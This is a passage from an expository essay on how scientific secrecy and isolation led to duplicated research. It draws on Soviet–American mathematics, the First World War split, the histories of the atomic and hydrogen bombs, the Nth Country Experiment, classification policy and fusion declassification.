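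Diaconis had spent time on the problem, but it seems few Americans could have duplicated the Soviet work. In the disclosure-lag model, specialisation reduces the number of outside groups working on each problem, and halving that number halves the repeated effort but doubles the average wait for an independent solution. A barrier between two communities with different specialities therefore causes less duplication, but each side may go without the other's results for much longer.

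American citations suggest that the neglect was widespread. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Newer Soviet work accounts for some of this, so Borjas and Doran also did an analysis limited to citations of papers from before 1990. They fitted a curve to the yearly share going to older Soviet papers, allowing for a jump in 1990, and found a jump of about 40%. The papers had not changed, so the increase must come from changes in who read them and how easily they could do so. Some of it may come from émigrés who cited their own earlier papers from new American addresses, which would make the change in Americans' reading smaller than 40%.

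Much of the older work had been available in English because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. In January 1962, NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt with an "unexpected boundary" 40,000 miles from the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and translated editions of two Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. As with affine scaling, the barrier was inattention. The duplication probably wasted little work, since NASA would presumably have launched the satellite anyway and a second measurement is a useful check.

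Mathematical economics had the same problem. According to *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024), few people read even the Soviet work that had been translated, and Soviet scholars almost never submitted papers to international economics journals. Books were a bigger gap, because Soviet scientists often saved their best results for them and Western publishers translated very few.

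### Knowledge that stayed in the seminar room

Soviet mathematicians also passed on a great deal in person. Moscow University had dozens, if not hundreds, of open seminars, according to a talk published by Serious Science. According to *Creative Discomfort*, Israel Gelfand started the largest one in 1943, and anyone could attend, from talented schoolchildren to scholars barred from official institutions. Beilinson (2015), in *I.M.Gelfand and his seminar*, remembers dozens of people gathering outside the auditorium beforehand to talk and exchange books and texts.

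From the late 1960s, Soviet universities and institutes increasingly excluded Jews and political dissidents, and more mathematical work moved into private homes. *The Kitchen and the Dacha* (Gerovitch, 2024) describes mathematicians working together in their flats and in dachas, or country cottages. Gelfand worked at a defence institute that his students could not enter, so he received them at home. One student remembers four co-authors in the flat at once, three in separate rooms and one in the kitchen, and Gelfand visiting each of them three times in a night. Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro lost his university post after he signed a protest letter, but he kept advising Grigory Margulis and Vladimir Drinfeld informally. Both later won the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics.

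These meetings probably prevented a good deal of duplicated research inside the Soviet Union. Someone who presents an idea to a room of specialists can learn at once that it is already known, or that a colleague tried it and failed.

The seminars could also strengthen the specialisation, because Soviet mathematicians tended to gather around powerful leaders and work on what those leaders preferred. Gerovitch lists this among the system's drawbacks, along with the tendency of private circles to cut themselves off. Margulis thought that circles degenerate as students train their own students and nobody joins from outside.

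Foreigners had little access to any of this. When the American mathematician Paul Halmos spoke at a Leningrad seminar, about 200 people came, and the dean reprimanded the host for not asking permission first. The Moscow telephone exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States.

Most of the evidence about the seminars comes from interviews and memoirs, which Gerovitch warns are often nostalgic and tend to make the past seem tidier than it was. These sources show convincingly that people shared results outside official channels, but any estimate of how much repeated work this prevented is a guess.

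### American output after the Soviet arrivals

Borjas and Doran identified 29,392 American and 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had published at least one paper between 1970 and 1989. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of the Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans.

To measure exposure to the newcomers, Borjas and Doran compared the mix of fields in each American's earlier papers with the Soviet mix. Their main measure is a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. They then estimated

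papers per year = personal level + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap × T

where T is 0 before 1992 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient θ shows whether mathematicians with Soviet-style interests did better or worse after 1992, compared with other Americans and with their own earlier record. It came out negative, as did most of the related estimates.

| Outcome after 1992 | Group or comparison | Estimated change |
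| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per year | Full overlap against none | −0.13 (standard error 0.04) |
| Citations to each year's papers | Full overlap against none | −19.6 (standard error 1.6) |
| Rate of giving up publishing | Full overlap against none | About 50% higher |
| The same, in the first ten years of a career | Full overlap against none | About three times as high |
| Papers among the most-cited 10% | Quarter with the most overlap | About 18% fewer |
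| Papers among the most-cited 10% | Quarter with the least overlap | No clear change |

The average American thesis adviser in the study had an overlap of 0.09 with the Soviet mix of research interests, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over 17 years, or 3% of the average American's output. The larger estimate of 0.13 papers a year, which comes to 2.2 papers or about a third of that output, applies to people whose interests matched the Soviet mix very closely, and hardly anyone's did. Likewise, the estimated loss of nearly 20 citations a year cannot describe a typical person, because it is more than twice what the average American had been receiving.

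The drop in papers is also less certain than the drop in citations. A second measure of overlap, based on the number of Soviet papers in each American's fields, gives a fall of only 0.05 papers a year, which could be due to chance. Citations fell clearly on all three measures of overlap that Borjas and Doran tried.

Total output in mathematics hardly changed after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States. A forecast based on careers up to 1991 had American mathematicians publishing 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875 and the émigrés added 371, so the total fell 236 papers a year short. A second calculation, which runs to 2008, puts the total 284 papers a year above the forecast. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the forecasts are rough. Americans whose work overlapped least with Soviet research published 1,253 papers a year against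 a forecast of 901, although few Soviet mathematicians had entered their fields.

### Competition or duplication?

Some Americans in Soviet-style fields must have published less because they learned that somebody in Moscow had already proved their theorems. But competition for posts and journal pages would lower output in the same way, even if no two people had ever proved the same thing, so the losses alone don't show that duplication was the cause.

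The job market was tight. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, and people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in 1991–92. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting departments grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 over the following four years. Young mathematicians whose university hired an émigré became about ten percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, while their older colleagues were unaffected.

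This difference by age favours the competition explanation. A tenured professor is as likely as a beginner to learn that a theorem is already known, but much less likely to lose a job to a newcomer. The higher rate of giving up publishing was also concentrated among people in their first ten years. For more experienced people, the estimates on the main measure were small and could have been due to chance.

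Comparisons between countries are less decisive. Among the ten largest mathematical communities outside the Soviet Union, mathematicians whose interests resembled those of Soviet mathematicians lost more output where more émigrés settled and where local mathematicians published in more international journals. The first pattern suggests competition for jobs. The second could reflect competition or duplication, since a journal may turn down a paper in favor of a better Soviet paper or one with the same theorem. The Netherlands received only seven émigrés, yet its most exposed mathematicians lost at least as much output as their American counterparts. The study does not compare the theorems themselves, which would be necessary to measure duplication directly.

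In *Cognitive Mobility* (2012), the same economists found that many American mathematicians also changed fields in response to the influx. During the Cold War, American mathematicians had chosen their problems knowing much less about what Soviet mathematicians were doing.

### Larger teams in Soviet-strong fields

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that research teams grew more after the fall of the Iron Curtain in the areas of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest. This gives some indication that the Soviet work was new to the West. They explain the growth with the knowledge burden hypothesis, which says that when there is suddenly more to learn in a field, people specialise more narrowly and need more co-authors, because one person can master only so much. Their earlier working paper, *Does Knowledge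 Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), also found that citations to Soviet work rose more in those areas.

If Soviet mathematicians had mostly proved theorems already known in the West, their papers would have added little to this burden. The growth in teams therefore suggests that the two sides knew different things even in areas where both were active. A poor job market may also have encouraged collaboration, and jobs were scarcest in the same areas, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But teams grew outside the United States too, which makes a purely American explanation less likely.

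Working with an émigré seems to have protected Americans from some of the losses. Among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, those who never co-wrote a paper with an émigré produced about 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% after 1992. Those who did showed neither a decline nor an increase. Students of émigré advisers later published about 0.2 more papers a year than other students at the same institutions. Both results may reflect useful Soviet knowledge, but another possible explanation is that able people tend to find good co-authors and advisers.

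### The breakdown of 1914

The First World War split scientists who had been in close contact into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and lists of university scientists from around the world.

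After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to work produced at home. Scientists most likely did not know about the new papers. Iaria and colleagues found that citations to the opposing camp's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, and a patriotic refusal to cite the enemy would probably have reduced those too.

The two camps also began to study different subjects. Iaria and colleagues used a program to measure how similar paper titles were, based on their words. Similarity between the camps fell by half a standard deviation relative to similarity within a country, while similarity between allied countries did not fall significantly. Scientists who mainly repeated each other's work would have kept writing about the same things, so this is fairly good evidence of divergence. However, titles can mislead when each side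 invents its own vocabulary. A paper on Kantorovich's resolving multipliers and one on shadow prices would look unrelated, although they concern the same idea.

Output fell most among scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied on research from home. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Affected scientists also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, such as "isotope" and "hormone".

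The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the result holds after allowing for changes that affected particular fields within each camp, and after leaving out chemists, who did the most weapons work. Obituaries show no unusual death rate among the scientists who had relied on foreign research.

This decline probably occurred because many scientists could not continue their work without the missing results. Duplication alone would not easily produce it, since someone who unknowingly repeats a German result can still publish it at home. But some of the lost output may be hidden duplication. A biochemist who spent a year re-establishing a fact already known in Berlin, just to use it in the next experiment, would have published less and left no published rediscovery to count.

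In 1914, American biochemists lost access to research they had been using, while American mathematicians in the 1990s gained access to research they had mostly done without and had to compete with the people who produced it. The length of the separation probably also matters. Just after a barrier goes up, both sides are still working on the same open problems, so they are likely to solve some of them twice. After decades apart they share fewer problems, and nobody on one side may be looking for a result that the other withholds.

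## Atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1968, and each kept its methods secret. Unlike Soviet and American mathematicians, who had drifted into different subjects by the 1980s, the weapons laboratories were all trying to build the same weapon, so they had far more work to duplicate. But spies, fallout and public announcements carried information between them, and only some of the later results were rediscoveries.

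### Physicists stop publishing

In the United States, physicists imposed secrecy on fission research before the government did. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If this also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction can follow. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, began urging colleagues in America and Europe not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews.

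In March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University found that fission releases neutrons, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris made the same discovery and published first. Szilard's friends cabled to ask for silence, but Joliot refused. His group doubted that every laboratory would keep such an agreement, and it stood to lose credit and research money to anyone who broke it. Fear of losing priority, which often makes scientists hide results, led the group to publish. The group's next paper, in April, prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

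Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American physicists followed in June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on the subject. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would not lose priority. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

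According to Weart, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a nuclear reactor would run with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. They had all read the same papers in early 1939, so it is not surprising that they took the same next step.

In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it would make a good moderator. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret but eventually agreed to do so. German physicists repeated the measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never managed to get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy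 also kept a useful result from British and French physicists, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to the New York Review of Books, the letter alone probably would not have made much difference, since Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the subject.

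Flerov's reasoning was still sound. When physicists abruptly stop publishing on the most exciting topic in their field, outsiders can infer that they were told to stop or agreed to. The secrecy was a fairly weak existence signal, because it showed that other countries took the bomb seriously but not that a bomb would work.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists made at least one important calculation about the bomb independently. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum showing that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had assumed. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton reached a similar conclusion in the Soviet Union by 1941, but the German invasion prevented them from publishing it. The historian David Holloway describes this in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History,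 2018). Both pairs built on a paper that Peierls had published openly, and he later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

Espionage makes it very difficult to tell which later Soviet results were independent. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow the MAUD report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, and Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. When Kurchatov saw the MAUD report that autumn, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

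Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they did their own work on those lines, as Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) recounts from Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb. Most of them did not know that their director had seen foreign reports, so they are less reliable witnesses to whether they copied a result than participants usually are.

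Soviet leaders responded much more strongly to the public explosion of an American bomb than to years of secret reports from spies. In September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading with Beria for more support, in a letter that contrasted the Soviet effort with the "colossal development" abroad (translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive). In May 1945 he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for his laboratory. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August, Stalin started a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it in some capacity. The spies had supplied far more technical detail, but the explosion proved that a bomb was possible.

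The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, as Khariton later acknowledged, so it cannot show how soon Soviet physicists would have produced their own design. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report that information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, is thought to have saved one or perhaps two years. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies combined.

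Khariton, the chief scientist of the Soviet bomb project, objected when former intelligence officers claimed the bomb as their achievement. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov, credits the physicists. Each side had a reputation to protect, but the two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a stolen description is of little use to people who cannot check it or build from it. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

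Espionage also saved little of the physical work. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. About 200,000 of the people in the 1951 count were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining at home, and over 200,000 worked in construction. That left around 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the production plants. Khariton recalled Kurchatov's opinion that 100 tons of uranium oxide, found hidden in a German town, had saved a year in building the first reactor. Even if the United States had published everything, the Soviet Union would still have needed the mines and factories. Most of the duplicated effort was therefore industrial, and only a small part was research.

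### Hydrogen bombs in five countries

A hydrogen bomb gets some of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable American design in early 1951. The table lists each country's first successful test of a high-yield hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between the tests |
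| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion and was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. American experts did not regard it as a true hydrogen bomb, because its design limited how far its power could be increased. The American date is also debatable, because the first American device, known as Mike, weighed some 80 tons and could not have been used as a weapon.

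Every country after the first knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but some took longer than others to build one. France tested an atomic bomb more than four years before China did, but tested a hydrogen bomb a year after China. Both had known since 1952 that such a bomb could be built, so priorities, resources or undiscovered leaks must explain the difference. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve.

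Britain is a doubtful case too. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had learned the key idea by analysing fallout from the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had collected and shared. The encyclopedia article *History of the Teller–Ulam design* calls the British work apparently independent, though it allows that American fallout data may have helped. Bethe was recalling in the late 1980s what British colleagues had told him in 1960. He also thought they had needed about three years after studying the fallout, but the British test came only two years after the Soviet one. He may be right about the source of the idea, but his recollection does not settle the question.

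### What Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on Teller's early plan for a hydrogen bomb, the Classical Super. He left the laboratory that June and confessed to spying in January 1950. A few days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. American officials then had to ask whether Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a head start.

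Bethe argued in May 1952 that what Fuchs knew would not have helped the Soviet Union build a hydrogen bomb. American calculations in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong, so a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's knowledge "must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that Soviet scientists could have reached a working design by modifying the early ideas, as he and Ulam had. He also feared that Fuchs had passed on an idea discussed in 1946 that later became central to the successful design. Their dispute had political consequences, because a Soviet lead would have embarrassed the people who had opposed Teller's plans, above all J. Robert Oppenheimer.

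Records from the Russian presidential archive later confirmed much of Bethe's argument and one of Teller's fears. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) summarises a history that German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist, based on these records. Intelligence about American research prompted the Soviet work on hydrogen bombs, but Fuchs's reports did not lead to a workable design. Fuchs had passed on the idea that worried Teller, although he told the FBI that he had not. The leak was of limited use because neither he nor the Soviet scientists saw the idea's importance in the late 1940s. Teller and Ulam did not see it either until about March 1951.

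The Classical Super was a dead end for both the United States and the Soviet Union. American scientists had largely given up on it by the end of 1950, but Soviet scientists kept working on their version until early 1954. Fuchs had told them about the plan, but he left Los Alamos well before anyone showed that it would fail. American secrecy then kept them from learning of the failure for more than three years. Bethe wrote that Americans could "only be happy" if the Soviet Union had wasted its effort this way. How much effort it wasted is unclear, because Soviet scientists were also working on a second design.

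That second design, which Andrei Sakharov proposed, became the 1953 bomb. It resembled one that Teller had thought of in 1946 and set aside, but Holloway and Goncharov both treat it as an original Soviet invention. Goncharov's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) similarly describes the early Soviet programme as one in which espionage helped with the theory but Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. On this reading, the Soviet Union rediscovered an American idea and then put much more work into it than the United States had.

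### Where the second Soviet design came from

The design the Soviet Union tested in 1955 used the same basic approach as Teller and Ulam's. Bethe had described their discovery as the product of several accidents, and in 1952 he thought it would be a "most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Hirsch and Mathews therefore proposed that Soviet scientists had analysed fallout from the Mike test, which contained evidence of how the bomb worked. Oppenheimer and the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush had worried about this before the test. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he would have expected the Soviet Union to need about three years.

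Hirsch and Mathews established that fallout from the Mike test could have helped Soviet scientists, but they acknowledged that they did not know whether the scientists had used it. The dates suggest that it did not help, since Soviet scientists first wrote down the new approach in January 1954, fourteen months after the test, and were still working on the failed design at about that time. Goncharov also found evidence that Soviet scientists had learned nothing of interest from the test.

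The case for independent discovery has grown stronger as Russia has released more documents. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue that intensive work on the 1953 bomb led Soviet scientists to the later one. In their January 1954 memorandum, Zeldovich and Sakharov presented the new approach as a way to use the earlier design. Even after developing their own version, Soviet scientists remained unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have taken credit for stealing the design if they could, because that would have discredited Sakharov, who had become a dissident. This last argument is weaker, since an intelligence service may have reasons to protect a source.

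Some doubt remains about whether Soviet physicists reached the hydrogen bomb idea independently. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how such a rare insight could have come to several of them at once, three years after Teller had it. According to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008), a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that a spy at Los Alamos had supplied it. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating. The simultaneous insight is not very suspicious in itself, because the physicists were working on the problem together. One of them later recalled rumours that credited Zeldovich, Sakharov, both or someone else.

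Independent discovery is therefore the likelier explanation, but the Soviet scientists had considerable help: they already had American ideas from 1946, and the American Mike test had shown them that a very large hydrogen bomb was possible. If nobody gave them the solution, Bethe must have overestimated the role of accident in the American discovery, because a second group reached the same approach within three years. Teller had objected to the word "accidental" at the time. The case suggests that other scientists could find the design fairly readily once somebody had exploded such a bomb, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the discovery would have taken without the American test.

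### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began testing whether physicists without access to secrets could design an atomic bomb. The experiment was named for the unspecified "Nth country" that American analysts worried would become the next nuclear power. It is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether outsiders can rediscover a secret weapon design. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about it.

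Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. They could use only open literature and unclassified technical support, including computers. All three received security clearances because American law would treat whatever they designed as secret from the moment they produced it, but they had to take care to avoid classified information.

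To prevent leakage, the organisers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert's raised eyebrows showed them that an idea was good or bad. Historians can rarely rule out such leakage in real cases, because a hint may pass in conversation and leave no trace.

Livermore expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three. The physicists had their first complete design by the end of 1965 and their final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States built during the war, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about a quick result.

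In April 1967 Livermore staged a hypothetical test of the design. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their final briefing at the laboratory. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited their report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. Nobody built the bomb, so this estimate relies on the judgement of Livermore's experts. Outsiders cannot check how good the design was, because government reviewers have removed the main conclusions and most technical details from the released reports.

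The three physicists had some advantages over the wartime scientists. They pointed out that they had known from the start that a bomb was possible and could read more than twenty years of open publications on related subjects. They also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. The experiment therefore tested how well secrecy worked in the 1960s, including any leaks. Officials worried about new nuclear powers needed to know this, but the experiment does not show whether three people could have done the same in 1940.

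Frank said that the three physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics, and that Livermore had selected them for their ability to do independent research. They did not have to find uranium, build a reactor or run a factory. According to one appendix, the plants to supply the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and then about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one, so their success is little evidence of how easily others could have come up with Teller and Ulam's design.

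A single trial also gives a very rough estimate of speed. If the discovery rate is constant, one success after three years gives a 95% confidence interval for the average wait of about ten months to more than a century. The true average was probably much closer to the lower end, because the physicists made steady progress and had a complete early design within two years. Repeating the experiment with several separate teams would have narrowed the range considerably.

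### How officials decide what to classify

American classification guidance requires officials to consider whether others could find the information anyway. In *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, a chapter of a manual that FAS hosts online, the classification specialist Arvin Quist lists three main questions for officials: whether the government can control the information, whether adversaries already have it, and whether they could readily obtain it through their own efforts without spying. If simple calculations, minor experiments or taking apart a product would reveal the information, classification may not be worthwhile, because it would delay adversaries only slightly and could slow American development more.

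Quist also asks officials whether they expect others to make the same discovery soon. He writes that some innovations become "somewhat inevitable" as knowledge accumulates and national needs direct attention to particular problems. He cites Merton's argument about multiple discoveries and turns it into practical advice on which secrets are worth keeping.

The advice is hard to follow when the other side is secretive too. American experts may know what foreign scientists say informally at conferences, but officials must rely on intelligence agencies to learn what foreign governments have classified. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before August 1953, so an official estimating in 1951 how long Teller and Ulam's idea would remain an American secret could have done little more than guess.

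Secrecy also causes duplication within a country. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* lists "needless duplication of effort" among the costs of classification. Westwick's *Secret Science* (2000) describes how scientists with clearances at the American weapons laboratories formed their own community, with secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees. These must have prevented some duplication by letting people at one laboratory learn what another had tried.

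Under the "need to know" rule, even people with clearances may see only the information that their own work requires. Quist notes that this can stop a scientist from fully discussing results or problems with another group. Classified research also relied more on written reports than on the informal conversations through which scientists often learn what has failed. Scientists without clearances had no access at all, which mattered most when secret work also had civilian uses, as fusion research did.

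## Controlled fusion and laser guide stars

Governments kept research on controlled fusion and laser guide stars secret for years and then released it on known dates, so the secret work can be compared with what others were doing at the same time. On 30 August 1958 the United States and Britain announced that they had declassified all their fusion research, just before a conference in Geneva where Soviet physicists also presented theirs. Physicists in the three countries had spent years on some of the same kinds of fusion machines. The US military released much of its work on laser guide stars in May 1991. Astronomers had only begun to repeat that research, and the prospect that they would repeat the rest helped prompt its release.

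### Fusion research in three countries

Fusion physicists wanted to generate electricity from the kind of reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb. Atomic nuclei repel each other, so the fuel, usually heavy hydrogen, has to reach around 100 million degrees before enough nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a suitably shaped magnetic field can hold the plasma away from the walls. A fusion reactor would also give off neutrons that could make plutonium for weapons, which was one reason for the secrecy.

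*The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) dates the official start of the American, British and Soviet programmes to 1951. A false report contributed to this timing, which suggests that an existence signal need not be true to start several groups searching at once. In March of that year President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that a laboratory there had achieved controlled fusion. After hearing the news, Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton, began working out how a reactor might hold its plasma. The report also seems to have hurried the Soviet government into a decision, which *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) dates to 5 May. Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already proposed a magnetic reactor in 1950, as *From MTR to ITER* (Kadomtsev, 1996) recounts.

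By 1958 physicists in the three countries had worked on four main kinds of device.

| Device | How it holds the plasma | Countries with a substantial effort by 1958 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinch | A current through the plasma creates a magnetic field around it, which squeezes it inwards | United States, Britain, Soviet Union |
| Mirror | The field is stronger at both ends of a tube, which turns many particles back | United States, Soviet Union |
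| Stellarator | Coils outside a closed tube twist the field so that the particles' sideways drifts largely cancel | United States |
| Tokamak | Coils create a strong field along a ring of plasma, and a current in the plasma adds the twist | Soviet Union |

American officials learned at Geneva that the Soviet work on pinches was comparable in scale to the American and British work. Soviet physicists had also built a series of increasingly large mirror machines, much like those at the Oak Ridge and Livermore laboratories. They did not appear to have a strong effort on anything like the stellarator, which Spitzer had invented.

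All three countries probably built pinches because the basic physics was public before the secrecy began. The American physicist Willard Bennett had published it in 1934. If each metre of a plasma column contains N nuclei and N electrons at temperature T, the magnetic squeeze balances the plasma's pressure when

μ₀I² = 16πNkT

where I is the current, μ₀ is the magnetic constant and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a given N, the temperature rises with the square of the current. With 10¹⁹ nuclei per metre, 100 million degrees requires about 740,000 amperes, which a large bank of capacitors can supply for a moment. Anyone who knew this equation could think of passing a huge current through hydrogen without help from a spy.

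The physicists also all ran into the same problem. If a pinched column bends slightly, the magnetic field is stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out, so it soon hits the wall. *60 years ago*, an article from the international fusion project ITER, quotes the writer Robin Herman on the "parallel history of frustration" that physicists discovered when they met at Geneva.

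### From Harwell to Geneva

In April 1956 Kurchatov, who still headed the Soviet nuclear programme, travelled to Britain with the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. He lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. He used equations and high-speed photographs to describe Soviet experiments on straight and ring-shaped pinches, including bursts of neutrons and X-rays that his colleagues could not fully explain. The surprise was that the Soviet Union had been doing fusion research for six years and now let its scientists talk about it. The physics itself revealed little, as ITER points out, because British and American physicists had been working along very similar lines.

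Western governments were slow to respond in kind, and some American officials suspected a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets. That June, TIME's *Magnetic Bottle* (1956) reported that the American programme had come "ever so slightly into the open". Soviet and Western physicists met in Stockholm in August and in Venice the next year. In January 1958 the United States released information about its pinches, and in May American physicists described their other devices at a meeting of the American Physical Society. The Geneva conference therefore completed a gradual release. Disclosure took about five years for the Soviet pinches and seven for the stellarator.

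In his lecture at Harwell, Kurchatov had warned that neutrons from a pinch need not come from fusion in a hot plasma. In January 1958 British physicists at Harwell nevertheless announced that neutrons from ZETA, their large ring-shaped pinch, probably did. Other scientists were sceptical, and within months the British found that the neutrons had a different cause. According to *V. D. Shafranov and tokamaks*, one of the young theorist Vitalii Shafranov's first special tasks in Moscow was to investigate the secret of ZETA. Publishing the British results at least let outsiders challenge the claim quickly, and Curli thinks the episode helped to speed up declassification.

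At Geneva, Teller commented on "how closely parallel the developments in the different countries are". ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* quotes his explanation that everybody lives in the same world and obeys the same laws of nature. Those laws cannot be the whole explanation, because they also allowed the stellarator and the tokamak, each of which only one country had pursued seriously. The physicists had also read the same prewar papers, and the British and Americans had exchanged secret results. The parallel work on pinches is therefore only modest evidence that isolated groups will reach the same ideas.

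Several fusion teams independently found that pinches were unstable. Some of this effort was wasted, because one or two teams could have established the result, and sharing it early would have let the others try something else.

### What happened to each device

During the 1960s most physicists stopped seeing the simple pinch as the best route to fusion. Work on mirrors benefited sooner from the new openness. In a simple mirror machine the plasma slips sideways to where the field is weaker. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Ioffe added extra conductors so that the field became stronger in every direction away from the plasma, which then stayed in place much longer. In 1964 the Princeton physicist Amasa Bishop wrote that Ioffe's results had accelerated a similar change in American designs. American physicists had years of experience with their own mirror machines, so they could use the improvement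 immediately.

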